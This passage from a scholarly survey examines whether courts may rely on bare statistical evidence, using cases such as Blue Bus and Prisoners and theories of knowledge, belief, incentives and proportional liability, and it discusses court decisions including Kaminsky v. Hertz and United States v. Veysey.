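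Blome-Tillmann borrows the philosopher David Lewis's definition, on which evidence rules out a possibility if you would not have had that evidence had the possibility been actual. A witness's report of a blue bus rules out the possibility that she correctly saw a red one, since she would then have said "red". It does not rule out the possibility that she hallucinated, but a court can ignore that until someone gives a reason to take it seriously. The fleet share does not rule out the possibility that the bus belonged to a competitor, and competitors' buses are too common for the court to ignore that possibility. In Prisoners, the court knows that one man stood aside, so it can hardly ignore the possibility that he is the defendant.

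The account then depends on what makes a possibility relevant. If a possibility is relevant whenever it is probable enough, the possibility that the bus was a competitor's is no more relevant than the possibility that a witness was mistaken when each has a probability of .2, and the account treats the two plaintiffs alike. If relevance depends on how easily the possibility could have come about, the account has the same problems as safety accounts. If it depends on normality, the account has the same problem with DNA evidence as Smith's. Lewis held that attending to a possibility makes it relevant, but a defence lawyer could then defeat any claim just by mentioning hallucinations.

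One could also let reasonable people judge which alternatives are relevant. This is close to what happens at trials, where lawyers raise alternatives and the court decides which ones need an answer. But if we decide that a competitor's bus is relevant because a verdict against Blue Bus seems wrong, we can't then use its relevance to show that the verdict is wrong.

The account does suggest why many of Tripp's participants would not rely on the weigh attendant. Reading his error rate may have made them feel they had to deal with the possibility that he was mistaken.

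Gardiner's account has more trouble with ordinary, closely fought civil cases. Suppose one doctor testifies that a fall caused the plaintiff's back pain, another blames an old illness, and the jury finds the first doctor slightly more convincing. The plaintiff should win on the preponderance of the evidence, although the illness is not a far-fetched explanation and nobody has ruled it out. Gardiner could say that evidence rules out possibilities to a greater or lesser degree and that a civil plaintiff needs only a low degree. But it would then be hard to say how ruling out a possibility to a low degree differs from making it less probable.

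### Knowing that something is probable

Blome-Tillmann concludes that the rival accounts all fail because they try to define two kinds of evidence, and recommends starting from knowledge instead. Sarah Moss develops such a view in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) and later work. On her account, legal proof requires knowledge, and a criminal court may convict only if it knows that the defendant is guilty.

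A civil court cannot need to know that the defendant is liable, because the plaintiff is supposed to win even if the jury thinks the claim only 60 per cent probable and so doesn't know that it is true. Moss answers that people can know probabilities as well as plain facts, as when a forecaster knows that it will probably rain. On this view, a civil court has to know that the defendant is more likely than not to be liable, and Ross points out that it can know this without believing outright that the defendant is liable. The forecaster may have known that rain was likely even if the day stayed dry. In the same way, a civil verdict can meet Moss's standard and still be mistaken, whereas a wrongful conviction cannot meet the criminal standard, because nobody can know that an innocent person is guilty.

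Prisoners is easy for Moss, since the court doesn't know that the defendant is guilty, just as the ticket holder doesn't know that ticket 72 lost. Blue Bus is harder, because a juror who has heard the fleet share seems to know that the bus was *probably* blue, just as the ticket holder surely knows that ticket 72 *probably* lost. Even Smith, who thinks nobody is entitled to conclude that Joe stole the television, allows that one could perhaps be justified in believing that he very likely did.

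Moss replies that knowing a probability also involves ruling out alternatives. One of them is that the individual is an exception to the statistics, and there can be moral reasons to keep that possibility in mind. A police officer clearly owes this to someone who belongs to a group with a high crime rate, but it is less clear that a jury owes it to a bus company. A juror might have a specific reason to think the company exceptional, such as unusually careful drivers, but then the probability was not .8 in the first place.

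The account also faces the legal objection that no rule of law gives defendants a right to be judged only on what the court knows. Judges ask juries whether a claim is more probable than not, or whether the prosecution has proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A defendant who appealed because the jury was right but did not *know* it was right would have trouble naming a rule the jury had broken. Moss can answer that the account explains what the familiar phrases mean and does not add a new right. That is a fair answer for "beyond a reasonable doubt", which courts have been reluctant to define, but it is less convincing for "more probable than not", which most people think they already understand. Lummus did require "actual belief" in *Sargent*, but a juror can believe something without knowing it.

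### Blame and belief

Perhaps belief is enough. In *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014), Lara Buchak distinguished believing something from having a high credence (degree of confidence) in it. Suppose your phone disappears from a room and only Jake or Barbara could have taken it. If men steal phones ten times as often as women, and you know nothing else about them, your credence that Jake took it should be about 10/11, or .91. It would still be wrong to blame him. But if a friend told you she had seen him take it, you could reasonably blame him, even if you trusted her less than you trust the statistics.

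Buchak argues that we blame people according to what we believe they did, and that statistics can raise our confidence without giving us grounds for belief. Ross lists this lack of support for outright belief among the standard explanations of the puzzle. Applied to Prisoners, the argument is that a conviction blames the defendant, blame requires a belief in his guilt, and the statistics justify only a credence of .96. Smith suggests that someone who concludes from the count of televisions that Joe is a thief does Joe an injustice, even if he never tells anybody.

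The account also fits the Wells effect. Participants who read only about the tracks may have had no belief about whose bus it was, and the investigator's opinion may have led them to form one without changing their probability estimates. Since reasonable people sometimes believe false things, a court can meet this standard and still make a mistake.

But the account doesn't explain what is wrong with believing that Jake took the phone, as plenty of people would. To explain that, Buchak needs some fault in the evidence, such as a missing causal connection or a lack of normic support, and she then faces the same difficulties as those proposals.

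It is also doubtful whether civil liability involves blame. Ross confines his defence of belief-like requirements to criminal law, partly because a civil court may find for a plaintiff with a credence of .51, which is too low for belief. In Blue Bus, the company has to pay for a driver's carelessness whether or not it did anything wrong itself. If anyone deserves blame, it is the driver, whom the verdict doesn't identify. A civil finding of fraud or assault does carry blame, and a finding that A climbed a fence to avoid paying carries milder blame. Buchak's argument therefore fits Prisoners much better than Blue Bus, with Gatecrasher somewhere in between.

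### When the statistics accumulate

The cases so far each rest on one statistic, but *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions* (Ross, 2020) combines several. The Blue Company runs 75 per cent of the buses on a route and the Red Company runs the rest. The bus that hit the pedestrian left fresh tyre marks from a brand used by 90 per cent of the Blue Company's buses and 5 per cent of the Red Company's. Police also find a hubcap on the road, of a kind fitted to 96 per cent of the blue buses and 2 per cent of the red ones. The companies' shares of the route give initial odds of 3 to 1 that the bus was blue, and the likelihood ratios are 18 for the tyres and 48 for the hubcap. If the two features are independent within each fleet, the odds that the bus was blue rise to 3 × 18 × 48, or 2,592 to 1.

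Ross thinks all this evidence is still statistical, since each item matters only because of how common some feature is in a group. But it is now hard to accept that the pedestrian should get nothing. In Ross's criminal version, all the prisoners escape after the attack in the prison yard, and police recapture one whose DNA matches the main profile on a knife left beside the body. The chance of a random match is one in ten million. Anyone who objects to statistical evidence as such would have to acquit him.

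To see what accumulation does by itself, it helps to start with a share that favours the defendant. Suppose a company runs 100 of the 1,100 buses on a road, so the odds that one of its buses caused an accident are 1 to 10. The bus left a tyre mark, a hubcap and a flake of paint. Each is of a kind that 90 per cent of the company's buses have and 9 per cent of the others, so each has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the three features are independent within each group of buses, the odds become

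(1/10) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100, or 100 to 1.

The tyre mark alone makes the odds even, which is just short of the civil standard. The hubcap raises them to 10 to 1 and the paint to 100 to 1, a probability of .99. We would expect about 73 of the company's buses to have all three features, and fewer than one of the thousand other buses.

Normic support seems to be missing however many such items the plaintiff collects. Another company's bus could just happen to have the same tyres, hubcaps and paint, as an innocent man could just happen to have the killer's DNA profile. Ross grants that Smith's theory formally allows several statistics to provide normic support together even if none does alone. But Smith would then have to explain why the same isn't true of lotteries. It would be odd if you could know that you had not won all three of three small lotteries, but not that you had lost one enormous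 lottery with the same chance of winning. In *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, Smith discusses a related puzzle about what we can justifiably believe about remarkable results of random processes, such as a series of coin flips, and says it has no obvious solution on any theory.

Gardiner's account is more flexible. Each new item of evidence narrows the ways the plaintiff could be wrong, until a mistake would require another company's bus with the same tyres, hubcap and paint. A court might reasonably call that too far-fetched to matter in a civil case. But it is about as probable as ticket 72 winning, which the ticket holder is not supposed to ignore. So the account needs a measure of remoteness that counts three coincidences as more remote than one equally improbable draw.

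On Moss's account, the result depends on the standard of proof. A criminal court may still lack knowledge of guilt, for the same reason as the ticket holder, but a civil court can plausibly know that the company is *probably* responsible, because the figures could be badly wrong without changing that conclusion. If each likelihood ratio were 3 instead of 10, the odds would still be 2.7 to 1. The same reasoning would apply to a company that ran 99 per cent of the buses, however, so Moss may have to accept some verdicts that rest only on a very large market share.

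Buchak's account could explain why a verdict now seems acceptable, since most jurors would probably come to believe that the company did it. But the account would also have to show that their belief was reasonable.

Ross suspects that our reactions change for psychological reasons. According to a well-supported theory by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors turn evidence into a story. They can easily imagine a blue bus braking and losing a hubcap, while the company's innocence now requires several coincidences. John Hawthorne noticed a similar effect with lotteries. People happily claim to know that they won't win the New York lottery every year for thirty years, but they become less sure when someone compares this with a single huge lottery that offers the same chance. If vivid stories mislead us there, perhaps we should distrust our willingness to find liability on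 tyres and hubcaps. But an eyewitness also tells a vivid story, so we have the same reason to distrust our original preference for eyewitnesses over fleet shares.

A simpler explanation, which Ross passes over too quickly, is that the tyre mark and the hubcap came from the bus that hit the pedestrian, while that bus had no effect on the fleet share. Ross writes that the evidence would have been the same if a red bus had caused the accident. This is true of the fleet share, but 95 per cent of red buses would have left a different tyre mark. Someone who requires a causal connection or sensitivity can therefore accept the verdict here and still reject the one in the original Blue Bus case.

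One can check this with a case that has the same odds but no traces. Suppose one of eleven customers stole a watch. The defendant is in debt, has a previous conviction and belongs to a certain age group, and each of these independent facts is true of 90 per cent of such thieves and 9 per cent of other customers. The odds that he is the thief are again 100 to 1, but refusing to convict him on this evidence is much easier to defend. The subject of the statistics seems to matter more than their number. The number may also matter, since most participants refused to rely on Wells's tyre tracks alone, even though the tracks were also a trace of the accident.

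Ross mentions that courts need public confidence, which is one reason to treat the cases differently even if our reactions to them are biased. The House of Lords set aside its own ruling on the extradition of Augusto Pinochet because a judge had links to Amnesty International, which had intervened in the case, although nobody had shown that the judge was actually biased. If ordinary observers think a verdict based on three traces is fair and one based on a fleet share is unfair, a court has some reason to respect that. Ross calls this answer somewhat conservative, and it would give courts no reason to reject a fleet share if the public came to see relying on one as fair.

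## Incentives, fairness and the case for accepting statistics

A court might refuse a verdict to preserve public confidence, a reason unrelated to the quality of the evidence. A legal system also has to give people reasons to obey the law, treat defendants fairly and compensate people who suffer wrongful harm. Some scholars think these aims justify the reluctance to rely on statistics better than any theory of knowledge does. Others think the same aims show that courts should overcome it.

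### Why pay for a seat?

Enoch and colleagues base their argument about deterrence on work by the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico, who wrote about character evidence, such as a defendant's past crimes. When someone is deciding whether to break the law, his record already exists. If courts convict people largely on their records, his choice has little effect on whether he goes to prison, so the threat of prison gives him little reason to obey the law.

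They apply this to John, who is outside a stadium deciding whether to buy a ticket. His choice makes almost no difference to the share of gatecrashers in the crowd. If that share is 98 per cent and courts convict on it, John will be convicted even if he pays. If most of the crowd have paid, the same kind of figure will help to clear him even if he climbs the fence. In both cases, the risk of conviction gives him almost no incentive to buy a ticket.

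Let *a* be the probability that a court penalises John if he gatecrashes, *b* the probability that it penalises him if he pays, and *F* the size of the penalty. Gatecrashing then raises his expected penalty by (*a* − *b*)*F*. If the court relies on a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time, *a* is .7 and *b* is .3, so the increase is .4*F*. If the court relies on the fact that 70 per cent of the crowd gatecrashed, and a civil plaintiff needs only a probability above one half, it penalises John whether or not he paid. Both *a* and *b* are then 1, and gatecrashing does not raise his expected penalty.

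The argument is closely related to sensitivity. John asks what the court will do if he pays, and after he has gatecrashed, the court can ask what it would have done if he had paid. Enoch and colleagues think this is why evidence that fails to provide knowledge also tends to create bad incentives.

The argument doesn't quite work for Cohen's rodeo. If A is one of the 501 gatecrashers and had paid instead, the crowd would have split 500 to 500. The probability against him would have been exactly one half, which isn't enough for liability, so his payment would have protected him and everyone else. This problem depends on Cohen's exact numbers and disappears with a slightly larger majority of gatecrashers.

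More seriously, refusing the statistics may not deter John either. If there is no other evidence, a court that ignores the crowd figure never penalises him, so *a* and *b* are both 0 and the difference is still 0. Christian Dahlman's version of the argument is more cautious, since it doesn't imply that verdicts based on naked statistics weaken deterrence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that such verdicts add no incentive to obey the law, because they treat lawful and unlawful conduct alike.

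On the incentive argument, statistical evidence does harm only if it weakens an incentive that already exists. Suppose most spectators at an event climbed the fence without paying, and a camera would catch John 30 per cent of the time if he did the same. If the court ignores the proportion who didn't pay, climbing raises his chance of a penalty from zero to 30 per cent. If the court also relies on that proportion, he faces a certain penalty whatever he does, so the camera no longer gives him a reason to pay. But if he could buy a ticket and keep the stub, a court that relied on the proportion would penalise him for climbing and clear him if he paid, which would deter him much more than the camera does. Spectators would then have to prove their innocence, which many people would consider unfair, but that objection is separate from the one about incentives.

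Enoch and colleagues mention several complications, including the saved ticket. Another is that convicting people on their records gives everyone else a reason not to acquire a record. Sanchirico's argument also seems to count against evidence of motive, since motive exists before the crime too, yet few people object to such evidence.

In Prisoners, a man who knows that the others are about to attack the guard has nothing to lose by joining in, whether the court will convict him anyway or acquit everybody. Deterrence therefore gives the court no clear reason to acquit him. Enoch and colleagues accept that they have no practical reason against using statistics where incentives don't favour refusing them.

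### A hundred bus accidents

They also concede that Blue Bus is more complicated than John's case. A bus company decides how long its drivers work, how many trips to run and what precautions to take, and these decisions affect many accidents. Even if courts sometimes hold the company liable for other companies' accidents, it still pays less if it has fewer of its own.

An invented example shows how much the choice of liability rule matters. Suppose a town has 100 bus accidents in a year, each causing a loss of $10,000, and nobody can tell whose bus was involved in any of them. The Blue company runs 80 per cent of the buses and causes 80 of the accidents, and the Red company causes the other 20. The table compares three rules with what would happen if courts knew which company caused each accident. The last two columns show how much a company saves by preventing one of its own accidents.

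| Rule | Loss left with victims | Paid by the wrong company | Blue pays in total | Red pays in total | Blue saves per accident prevented | Red saves per accident prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts know the truth | $0 | $0 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Blue always pays | $0 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Split every award 80:20 | $0 | $320,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
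| Nobody pays | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

David Kaye's work on the civil standard supports making Blue pay every time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he showed that a threshold of .5 minimises the expected rate of mistaken decisions, whatever mix of cases comes to court. This result follows from Kaplan's formula for weighing mistakes if both kinds count equally.

It may seem that splitting the awards would reduce the error further, but it increases it. Let *p* be the probability that Blue was responsible and *s* the share of each loss that Blue pays, with Red paying the rest. The expected share that falls on the wrong company is

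*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s* = *p* − (2*p* − 1)*s*.

If the probability *p* that Blue caused the loss is .8 and Blue pays a share *s* of it, the expected share paid by the wrong company is .8 − .6*s*. This is .32 when Blue pays 80 per cent and .2 when it pays everything. Whenever *p* is above one half, the wrong company's expected share is lowest if the company more likely to be responsible pays the whole loss.

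The case for proportional liability, in which each possible wrongdoer pays according to the probability that it caused the harm, must therefore rest on other arguments. One is that each company ends up paying the right total, which matters because companies presumably care more about their annual bill than about which accident each payment was for. Another is that large mistakes may be disproportionately bad. If Blue always pays, there are 20 mistakes of $10,000, whereas splitting the awards produces 80 mistakes of $2,000 and 20 of $8,000. If the badness of a mistake grows with the square of its size, splitting does a fifth less harm, and the best share for Blue equals its probability of having caused the accident.

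Richard Posner pointed out in 1973 that making Blue pay every time also has an economic cost, because the largest company pays for everybody's accidents. In the table, Blue pays $12,500 for each accident it causes and Red pays nothing, so Red can charge lower fares without being any safer or more efficient. Each company has a reason to stay below half the market, and if three companies had 40, 35 and 25 per cent, no victim could recover from any of them. But this doesn't explain the reluctance in every version of the case. In Wells's story about Mrs Prob's dog, the two companies had ten buses each, so a verdict based on the tyre tracks would not have penalised size.

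The last two columns also complicate the case for proportional liability. If Blue always pays, it has the right incentive to prevent its own accidents, but Red has none. Splitting the awards by fleet share gives Red some incentive, but only a fifth of what it should have, because most of the benefit from its care goes to Blue. Each company also pays the right total only if accidents are proportional to fleet size. If Red's drivers became careless and caused 40 accidents while Blue's still caused 80, Blue would pay $960,000 for accidents that did $800,000 in damage. Letting a company prove that it is safer than its rivals would correct some of this.

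In Blue Bus, courts are supposed to make neither company pay, which is the worst rule for deterrence. Neither company saves anything by being careful, except in accidents where better evidence turns up. Reinganum (2010), in *Population-Based Liability Determination, Mass Torts, and the Incentives for Suit*, finds that deciding liability for a whole population of cases, rather than case by case, raises defendants' expected costs and so increases their incentive to take care. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021), in *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, argue that Enoch and his co-authors are wrong about incentives in some important ways. Hawthorne and his colleagues think the best incentive-based case for relying on statistics comes from lawsuits over toxic substances, and that Blue Bus provides a much weaker one.

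Proportional liability looks less attractive in the rodeo case. If a seat cost $1, the organisers are owed $501, but they could collect $1,000 by suing everyone in the stands. Krauss suggests that they might instead recover 51 cents from each spectator. The exact figure is 50.1 cents, which would bring in $501, but about $250 of that would come from the 499 people who had already paid. A bus company that pays for some of its rival's accidents recovers the money when the rival pays for some of its own, but a paying spectator who attends one rodeo has no such offset and ends up paying about $1.50 for a $1 seat.

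### Free agents and public verdicts

Some people will think this accounting leaves out what is wrong with making the honest spectator pay. He did what the law required, and the court holds him liable because of what other people did. In the early 1990s, David Wasserman based an objection on a defendant's right to be treated as an individual. As Krauss explains, he objected to inferring how the defendant behaved from how often other people behave that way. Wasserman thought fingerprint analysis might be unproblematic because it relies on the frequency of ridge patterns rather than of conduct.

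Amit Pundik, another legal scholar, concluded in 2008 that nobody had found a defect in quality unique to statistical evidence. He has since developed an argument about freedom close to Wasserman's. He argues that a court can't consistently blame someone for his conduct and infer that conduct from how people like him usually behave. Blaming him assumes that he chose freely and could have done otherwise, while the inference treats his conduct as the product of something he has in common with them.

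This is a good objection to convicting someone of burglary because he has burgled before, or because people from his background often do. It fits Prisoners less well, because the count of attackers records what the men did after each had made his own choice, including the defendant, rather than predicting what a man in that yard would do. One can accept that every prisoner acted freely and still conclude that a prisoner picked at random probably attacked. The objection applies even less to Blue Bus, since the driver was negligent whichever company employed him, and a company's share of the traffic does not describe how anyone chooses to behave.

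In 1971 Tribe raised another moral worry, that there is something "intrinsically immoral" about condemning a man while telling oneself that there is a one in twenty chance he is innocent. Many people share this worry, but relying on testimony also risks condemning an innocent man, and it is hard to see how a defendant is better off when the juror doesn't know how large that risk is.

The legal scholar Alex Nunn considers what would happen if a court applied the evidence to everybody. The count in the prison yard is equally strong evidence against every prisoner. Convicting all of them would deny them due process, because the state would knowingly convict an innocent man. Nunn infers that convicting even one of them on that evidence denies him due process. Krauss replies that civil courts already tolerate a high rate of mistakes, and that it makes no difference in principle whether the mistakes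 occur in one group of linked cases or in many unrelated ones. That reply may be adequate for the rodeo, where a dollar is at stake, but it seems less so for Prisoners, where the state would knowingly imprison an innocent man for murder.

Nesson returned to the subject in a 1985 article, *The Evidence or the Event?*, where he argued that the public must be able to treat a verdict as a statement about what happened, not merely about the trial evidence. If a jury finds that Smith shot Jones, people can come to regard that as a fact. But if a court finds against Blue Bus because it runs 80 per cent of the buses, everybody can see that the court doesn't know whose bus it was. Nesson was willing to give up some accuracy to keep verdicts acceptable to the public.

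Ronald Allen criticised Nesson's thesis the following year, and Neil Cohen wrote about the drawbacks of seeking acceptable verdicts. A legal system that rejects accurate evidence to protect its reputation seems to deserve less trust. The public also cares about more than confident verdicts. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, thinks people would have seen it as unjust if courts had rejected every claim by workers with asbestos diseases because nobody could prove which employer's dust was to blame. A court can also make Blue pay 80 per cent of a loss without claiming to know whose bus it was. Nesson's argument is much stronger in criminal trials, where a court that convicts someone declares that they committed a crime.

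### Letting the plaintiff win

If these objections fail in Blue Bus, perhaps the plaintiff should win. This approach explains the common intuition away instead of justifying it. Adams (2023), in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*, calls it "rarely pursued", but it has had defenders for decades.

Jonathan Koehler and Daniel Shaviro argued in 1990 that courts would reach more accurate verdicts if they used more openly probabilistic evidence. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, also treats accuracy as a matter of justice to both sides. His example is a rape trial in which the only question is whether the woman consented. A false conviction punishes an innocent man for a terrible crime, and a false acquittal may unjustly humiliate a victim. Since either side may have a right that the court fails to honour, he thinks accuracy requires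 courts to favour whichever side is more likely to be correct. In Blue Bus, that side is the plaintiff, and in Prisoners a conviction is also very likely to be correct. But Koehler and Shaviro write that whether courts should use more of this evidence depends on how much one values other policies.

David Papineau and Larry Laudan are among those who regard the preference for traditional evidence as a bias. If it is, Blue Bus should be held liable and the prisoner convicted once the probability passes the relevant threshold. Psychologists have found that eyewitnesses are often unreliable and easy to influence, and that context can affect fingerprint examiners' judgments. These findings give us some reason to distrust the preference, but they don't tell us what to do in the case the puzzle describes, where a witness's testimony and the statistics yield the *same* probability.

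Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan offer a more qualified defense of legal probabilism. They suspect that our reactions to the standard hypotheticals may not carry over to realistic cases, and they let the threshold vary with the stakes. On their view, the plaintiff in Blue Bus should win if .8 is the right probability after the court has considered everything it knows about bus accidents. In Prisoners, the result depends on how high the threshold for murder should be. A court would convict the man in Nesson's yard at a threshold of .95 but not at .98, though at .98 it would still convict if ninety-nine of a hundred prisoners were killers.

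Krauss goes further and argues that statistical evidence should be enough by itself, in criminal as well as civil cases. He presumes that courts should give all relevant evidence its due weight, and he thinks a lack of knowledge is not enough to overcome that presumption. Refusing the evidence is also bad for injured people, victims of crime and their families, and anyone a guilty person harms later. He would therefore let the plaintiff win in Blue Bus and, if the probability met the criminal standard, convict in Prisoners.

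Krauss mostly sets aside what he calls policy reasons, including incentives and legitimacy, because weighing them would take empirical work he doesn't attempt. His argument works well against the view that courts must refuse statistics because they don't give knowledge. But it can't by itself show that courts should accept statistics all things considered, especially in the prison case, where the policy reasons matter most.

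Ross makes a narrower argument that is harder to resist. He calls a case an epistemic gap if someone has wrongfully caused harm, we can identify a group that must include the culprit, and the victim can't find the usual kinds of evidence about which member it was. Under a rule that statistics never suffice, every such victim loses, however strong the statistics and however serious the harm. A rule that protects defendants from mistaken verdicts can therefore be unjust to plaintiffs.

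To weaken the intuition about Blue Bus, Ross describes a Monopoly Bus Company that runs the only regular service on a route. Nearby cameras show that only one bus in 10,000 belongs to a private individual. Most theories of why a company's share of the buses cannot establish liability apply here too, yet denying the victim compensation seems hard to defend. Ross cites experiments from 1996 in which the Wells effect largely disappeared when the probability was 99.9 per cent. This fits the view that there is always some reason not to rely on statistics, but that a strong enough case for compensation outweighs it.

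In the ordinary Blue Bus case, Ross would split the loss between the companies by market share, which in his version is 65 per cent for Blue and 35 per cent for Red. If the court dismisses a claim worth *n*, the victim bears an injustice of *n*. If the court splits the loss, Red wrongly pays .35*n* when Blue was responsible, and Blue wrongly pays .65*n* when Red was responsible. Both amounts are smaller than *n*, so Ross concludes that splitting comes closer to justice even if the accident never happens again.

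This shows that some liability is better than none, but it doesn't show that splitting is the best rule. The expected mistake from splitting is .65 × .35*n* + .35 × .65*n*, or .455*n*, compared with .35*n* if Blue pays everything. Ross therefore needs his other reasons for preferring the split. If the two companies have similar safety standards, splitting makes each pay roughly for the risk it imposes on pedestrians, and less depends on luck.

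A remaining worry is that a company that did nothing wrong may have to pay. In the asbestos cases, every defendant had been negligent, and the court could be wrong only about whose negligence had caused the illness. In Blue Bus, one company may have been entirely careful on the night. Ross answers that bus companies could cheaply fit trackers to their buses, so they are partly responsible when nobody can tell whose bus it was. This is a good answer today, but it would not have worked against Rapid Transit in 1941. Ross also considers having the state compensate victims instead, but he doubts that taxpayers should pay for corporate negligence and notes that a court can't set up such a scheme.

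Ross doesn't extend the argument to convicting the prisoner. Criminal law treats a false conviction as much worse than a false acquittal, and proof beyond reasonable doubt is harder to reconcile with bare statistics. A prison sentence also creates a new harm that nobody has to bear, whereas the bus accident has already caused a $10,000 loss and the court can only decide who bears it. If the court doesn't make Blue pay, the loss stays with a victim who is certainly innocent.

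Sharing out the punishment makes this obvious. Krauss mentions a proposal by Anne Poulin that a prosecutor who can't prove which of two people fired a gun could admit that and ask for less punishment. Suppose murder carries twenty years and we apply the proportional rule to Nesson's twenty-five prisoners. Each gets 24/25 of the sentence, or 19.2 years. The total is 480 years, which is what the twenty-four killers deserve between them. But the man who refused to take part also serves 19.2 years, and few people would think the correct total made up for that.

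The guard's family could instead sue the prisoners for money, and Ross's argument would be stronger there, because without damages the family would bear the whole loss. But unlike a bus company, the man who stood aside had no easy way to record where he was.

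## Court decisions on identity: vehicles, shares and DNA

*Smith v. Rapid Transit* is the decision lawyers usually cite to show that courts reject naked statistical evidence. Other judges have since considered similar figures about tyres, trucks, company shares and DNA, and some have given them great weight. Allen and Smiciklas (2022), in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, dispute that American law has any general aversion to such evidence. In most of these cases the judges could rely on something besides the percentage, such as a name on a truck or the wording of a statute.

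### A tyre and a truck

In *Guenther v. Armstrong Rubber Co* (1969), a tyre exploded and hurt a mechanic who worked for Sears. Armstrong made between 75 and 80 per cent of the tyres Sears sold, and the mechanic argued that the company had therefore probably made the tyre that hurt him. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit said that a jury relying on those odds would only be guessing.

Ten years later a Michigan court was more receptive to statistical evidence. In November 1974 a sheet of ice had come off the top of a yellow truck with a Hertz logo and smashed the windscreen of a passing car. Joyce Kaminsky lost an eye. Nobody had read the truck's licence plate, but the parties agreed that Hertz owned about 90 per cent of the vehicles that looked like it. The rest belonged to licensees, franchisees or people who had bought them from Hertz with the logo still on. The trial judge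 ruled for Hertz, thinking that a verdict against it would be "guess and conjecture". Holbrook (1979), in *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp*, reversed that ruling and let the case go to a jury.

Holbrook mentioned the 90 per cent, but he relied mainly on a legal presumption. If a company's name is on a commercial vehicle, courts in several states presume that the company owns it, and the company may then offer evidence that it does not. Holbrook thought a business that advertises itself on the road should stand by the advertisement. He also noted that Hertz and its licensees had records that could show who owned the truck, while an injured driver might never find out. The presumption does not require a percentage, and in the Pennsylvania decision that Holbrook quoted with approval, the sign on the vehicle was enough.

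The case also included a little evidence about this particular truck. A couple had followed it for about two miles, about five car lengths behind, and had seen no other writing on it. Michigan required trucks to display the owner's name and address in letters at least three inches high, so Holbrook thought the absence of another name pointed to Hertz. This inference seems weak, because the law would have required an address on a Hertz truck too, and the couple had not seen one.

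Without the presumption, *Kaminsky* closely resembles Tribe's version of Blue Bus, with a logo and a colour scheme in place of blue paint. A court that followed Holbrook might well let Tribe's plaintiff reach a jury, at least if the company used the colour to identify its buses. Holbrook did not decide that Hertz was liable, and the Kaminskys still had the burden of proof. But Betty Smith lost at this same stage, before a jury had considered her evidence.

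### Why the plaintiff brought nothing better

Richard Posner, the judge who attributed the discomfort over Blue Bus to missing evidence, thought *Smith* and *Kaminsky* consistent. He explained why in *Howard v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (Posner, 1998). Dolores Howard had slipped in a puddle of liquid soap at a Wal-Mart in Cahokia, Illinois, in 1993. Nobody knew who had spilled it or how long it had been there, so to win she had to show that an employee had probably done it. She fell in the morning, when employees stock the shelves, and nobody found the leaking container. Howard argued that a customer would hardly have bought it, or put it in a trolley with other shopping. A jury awarded her $18,750. Posner upheld the award, although he thought the balance favoured her "surely only by a hair's breadth".

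Posner said that a plaintiff cannot win just by showing that the defendant runs 51 per cent of the buses, although he apparently should if a probability barely above 50 per cent is enough. Posner gave two reasons. A plaintiff who offers only that figure, without showing that he could not get anything better, may have investigated and found that the other company's bus hit him. That possibility brings the probability below 51 per cent. Or he may not have investigated, and then a court should not spend, say, $10,000 of public money on trying his case. Neither reason applied to Howard. Posner saw no sign that she was hiding anything, and he thought it unreasonable to expect a fuller investigation of such a small claim.

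The first reason works well at 51 per cent because almost any suspicion is enough to defeat the claim. If the plaintiff's silence is only 5 per cent more probable when the other company's bus hit him, the probability that the defendant's bus did so drops just below one half. At 90 per cent, the figure in *Kaminsky*, his silence would have to be at least nine times as probable. The second reason applies at any percentage, but only to plaintiffs who haven't looked for more evidence. Posner's argument therefore gives a court little reason to reject the claim of a plaintiff who has searched properly, found nothing, and can show that the defendant runs nine buses in ten.

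He came close to accepting this five years later, in the appeal of a serial arsonist. Four of John Veysey's homes had burned within 106 months, and an actuary testified that the probability of this happening by chance was one in 1.773 trillion. Veysey's lawyer argued that courts should never admit statistics to prove an element of a crime. Posner (2003), in *United States of America v. John Veysey*, rejected the argument. He wrote that eyewitnesses testify to probabilities too. The law also presumes that a properly addressed and stamped letter arrives, and this purely statistical presumption can decide a case. He added that a share much higher than 51 per cent would weaken the objection to letting a plaintiff win on bus statistics alone.

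Posner recognised that the actuary's figure was a poor example of statistical evidence. The calculation assumed that one fire in a person's home makes another no more likely, but careless people have more fires. It also used data on American houses in general rather than houses like Veysey's. To illustrate the method, Posner used a simpler figure of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious fire in any one house, which gives a 1 in a trillion chance of four fires. Suppose instead that one household in a hundred is so careless that each of its homes has a 1 in 20 chance of a fire, while the others are safe enough to keep the average at 1 in 1,000. The probability that a household picked at random has four fires is then about 1 in 16 million, some 60,000 times higher. The conviction stood because Veysey's lawyer had expressly declined to raise this objection and the other evidence was overwhelming.

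*People v. Collins*, decided in California in 1968, is the standard warning about such multiplication. Witnesses to a robbery had described a blonde woman with a ponytail and a Black man with a beard and moustache, who drove off in a yellow car. The prosecutor made up a frequency for each feature, such as one in ten for yellow cars, and multiplied them to get one in 12 million. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction. Nobody had offered evidence for any of the frequencies, and men with beards often have moustaches, so one cannot just multiply those two frequencies.

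### Shares from a mixed pool

In lawsuits over shares, nobody has to invent frequencies, because the shares can be counted. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a false statement in a registration statement, the document a company files before it offers shares to the public. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. But only someone who acquired "such security" can sue, and courts read this as a share issued under that particular document. Investors who bought later from other investors must trace their shares back to it. This is often impossible, because brokers hold most shares in a common pool under a single nominee's name, where nobody can follow an individual share.

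The software company pcOrder.com sold about 2.5 million shares in its initial public offering in February 1999. When Bret Beebe bought 1,000 shares on 19 April, the only shares on the market were from the offering, so his must have come from it and he could sue. By the end of June, when Gene Burke bought 3,000, some insiders' shares had entered the market, and shares from the offering made up 99.85 per cent of it. Burke and another investor, David Petrick, bought shares after a second public offering in December, when shares from the two offerings made up 91 per cent of the market.

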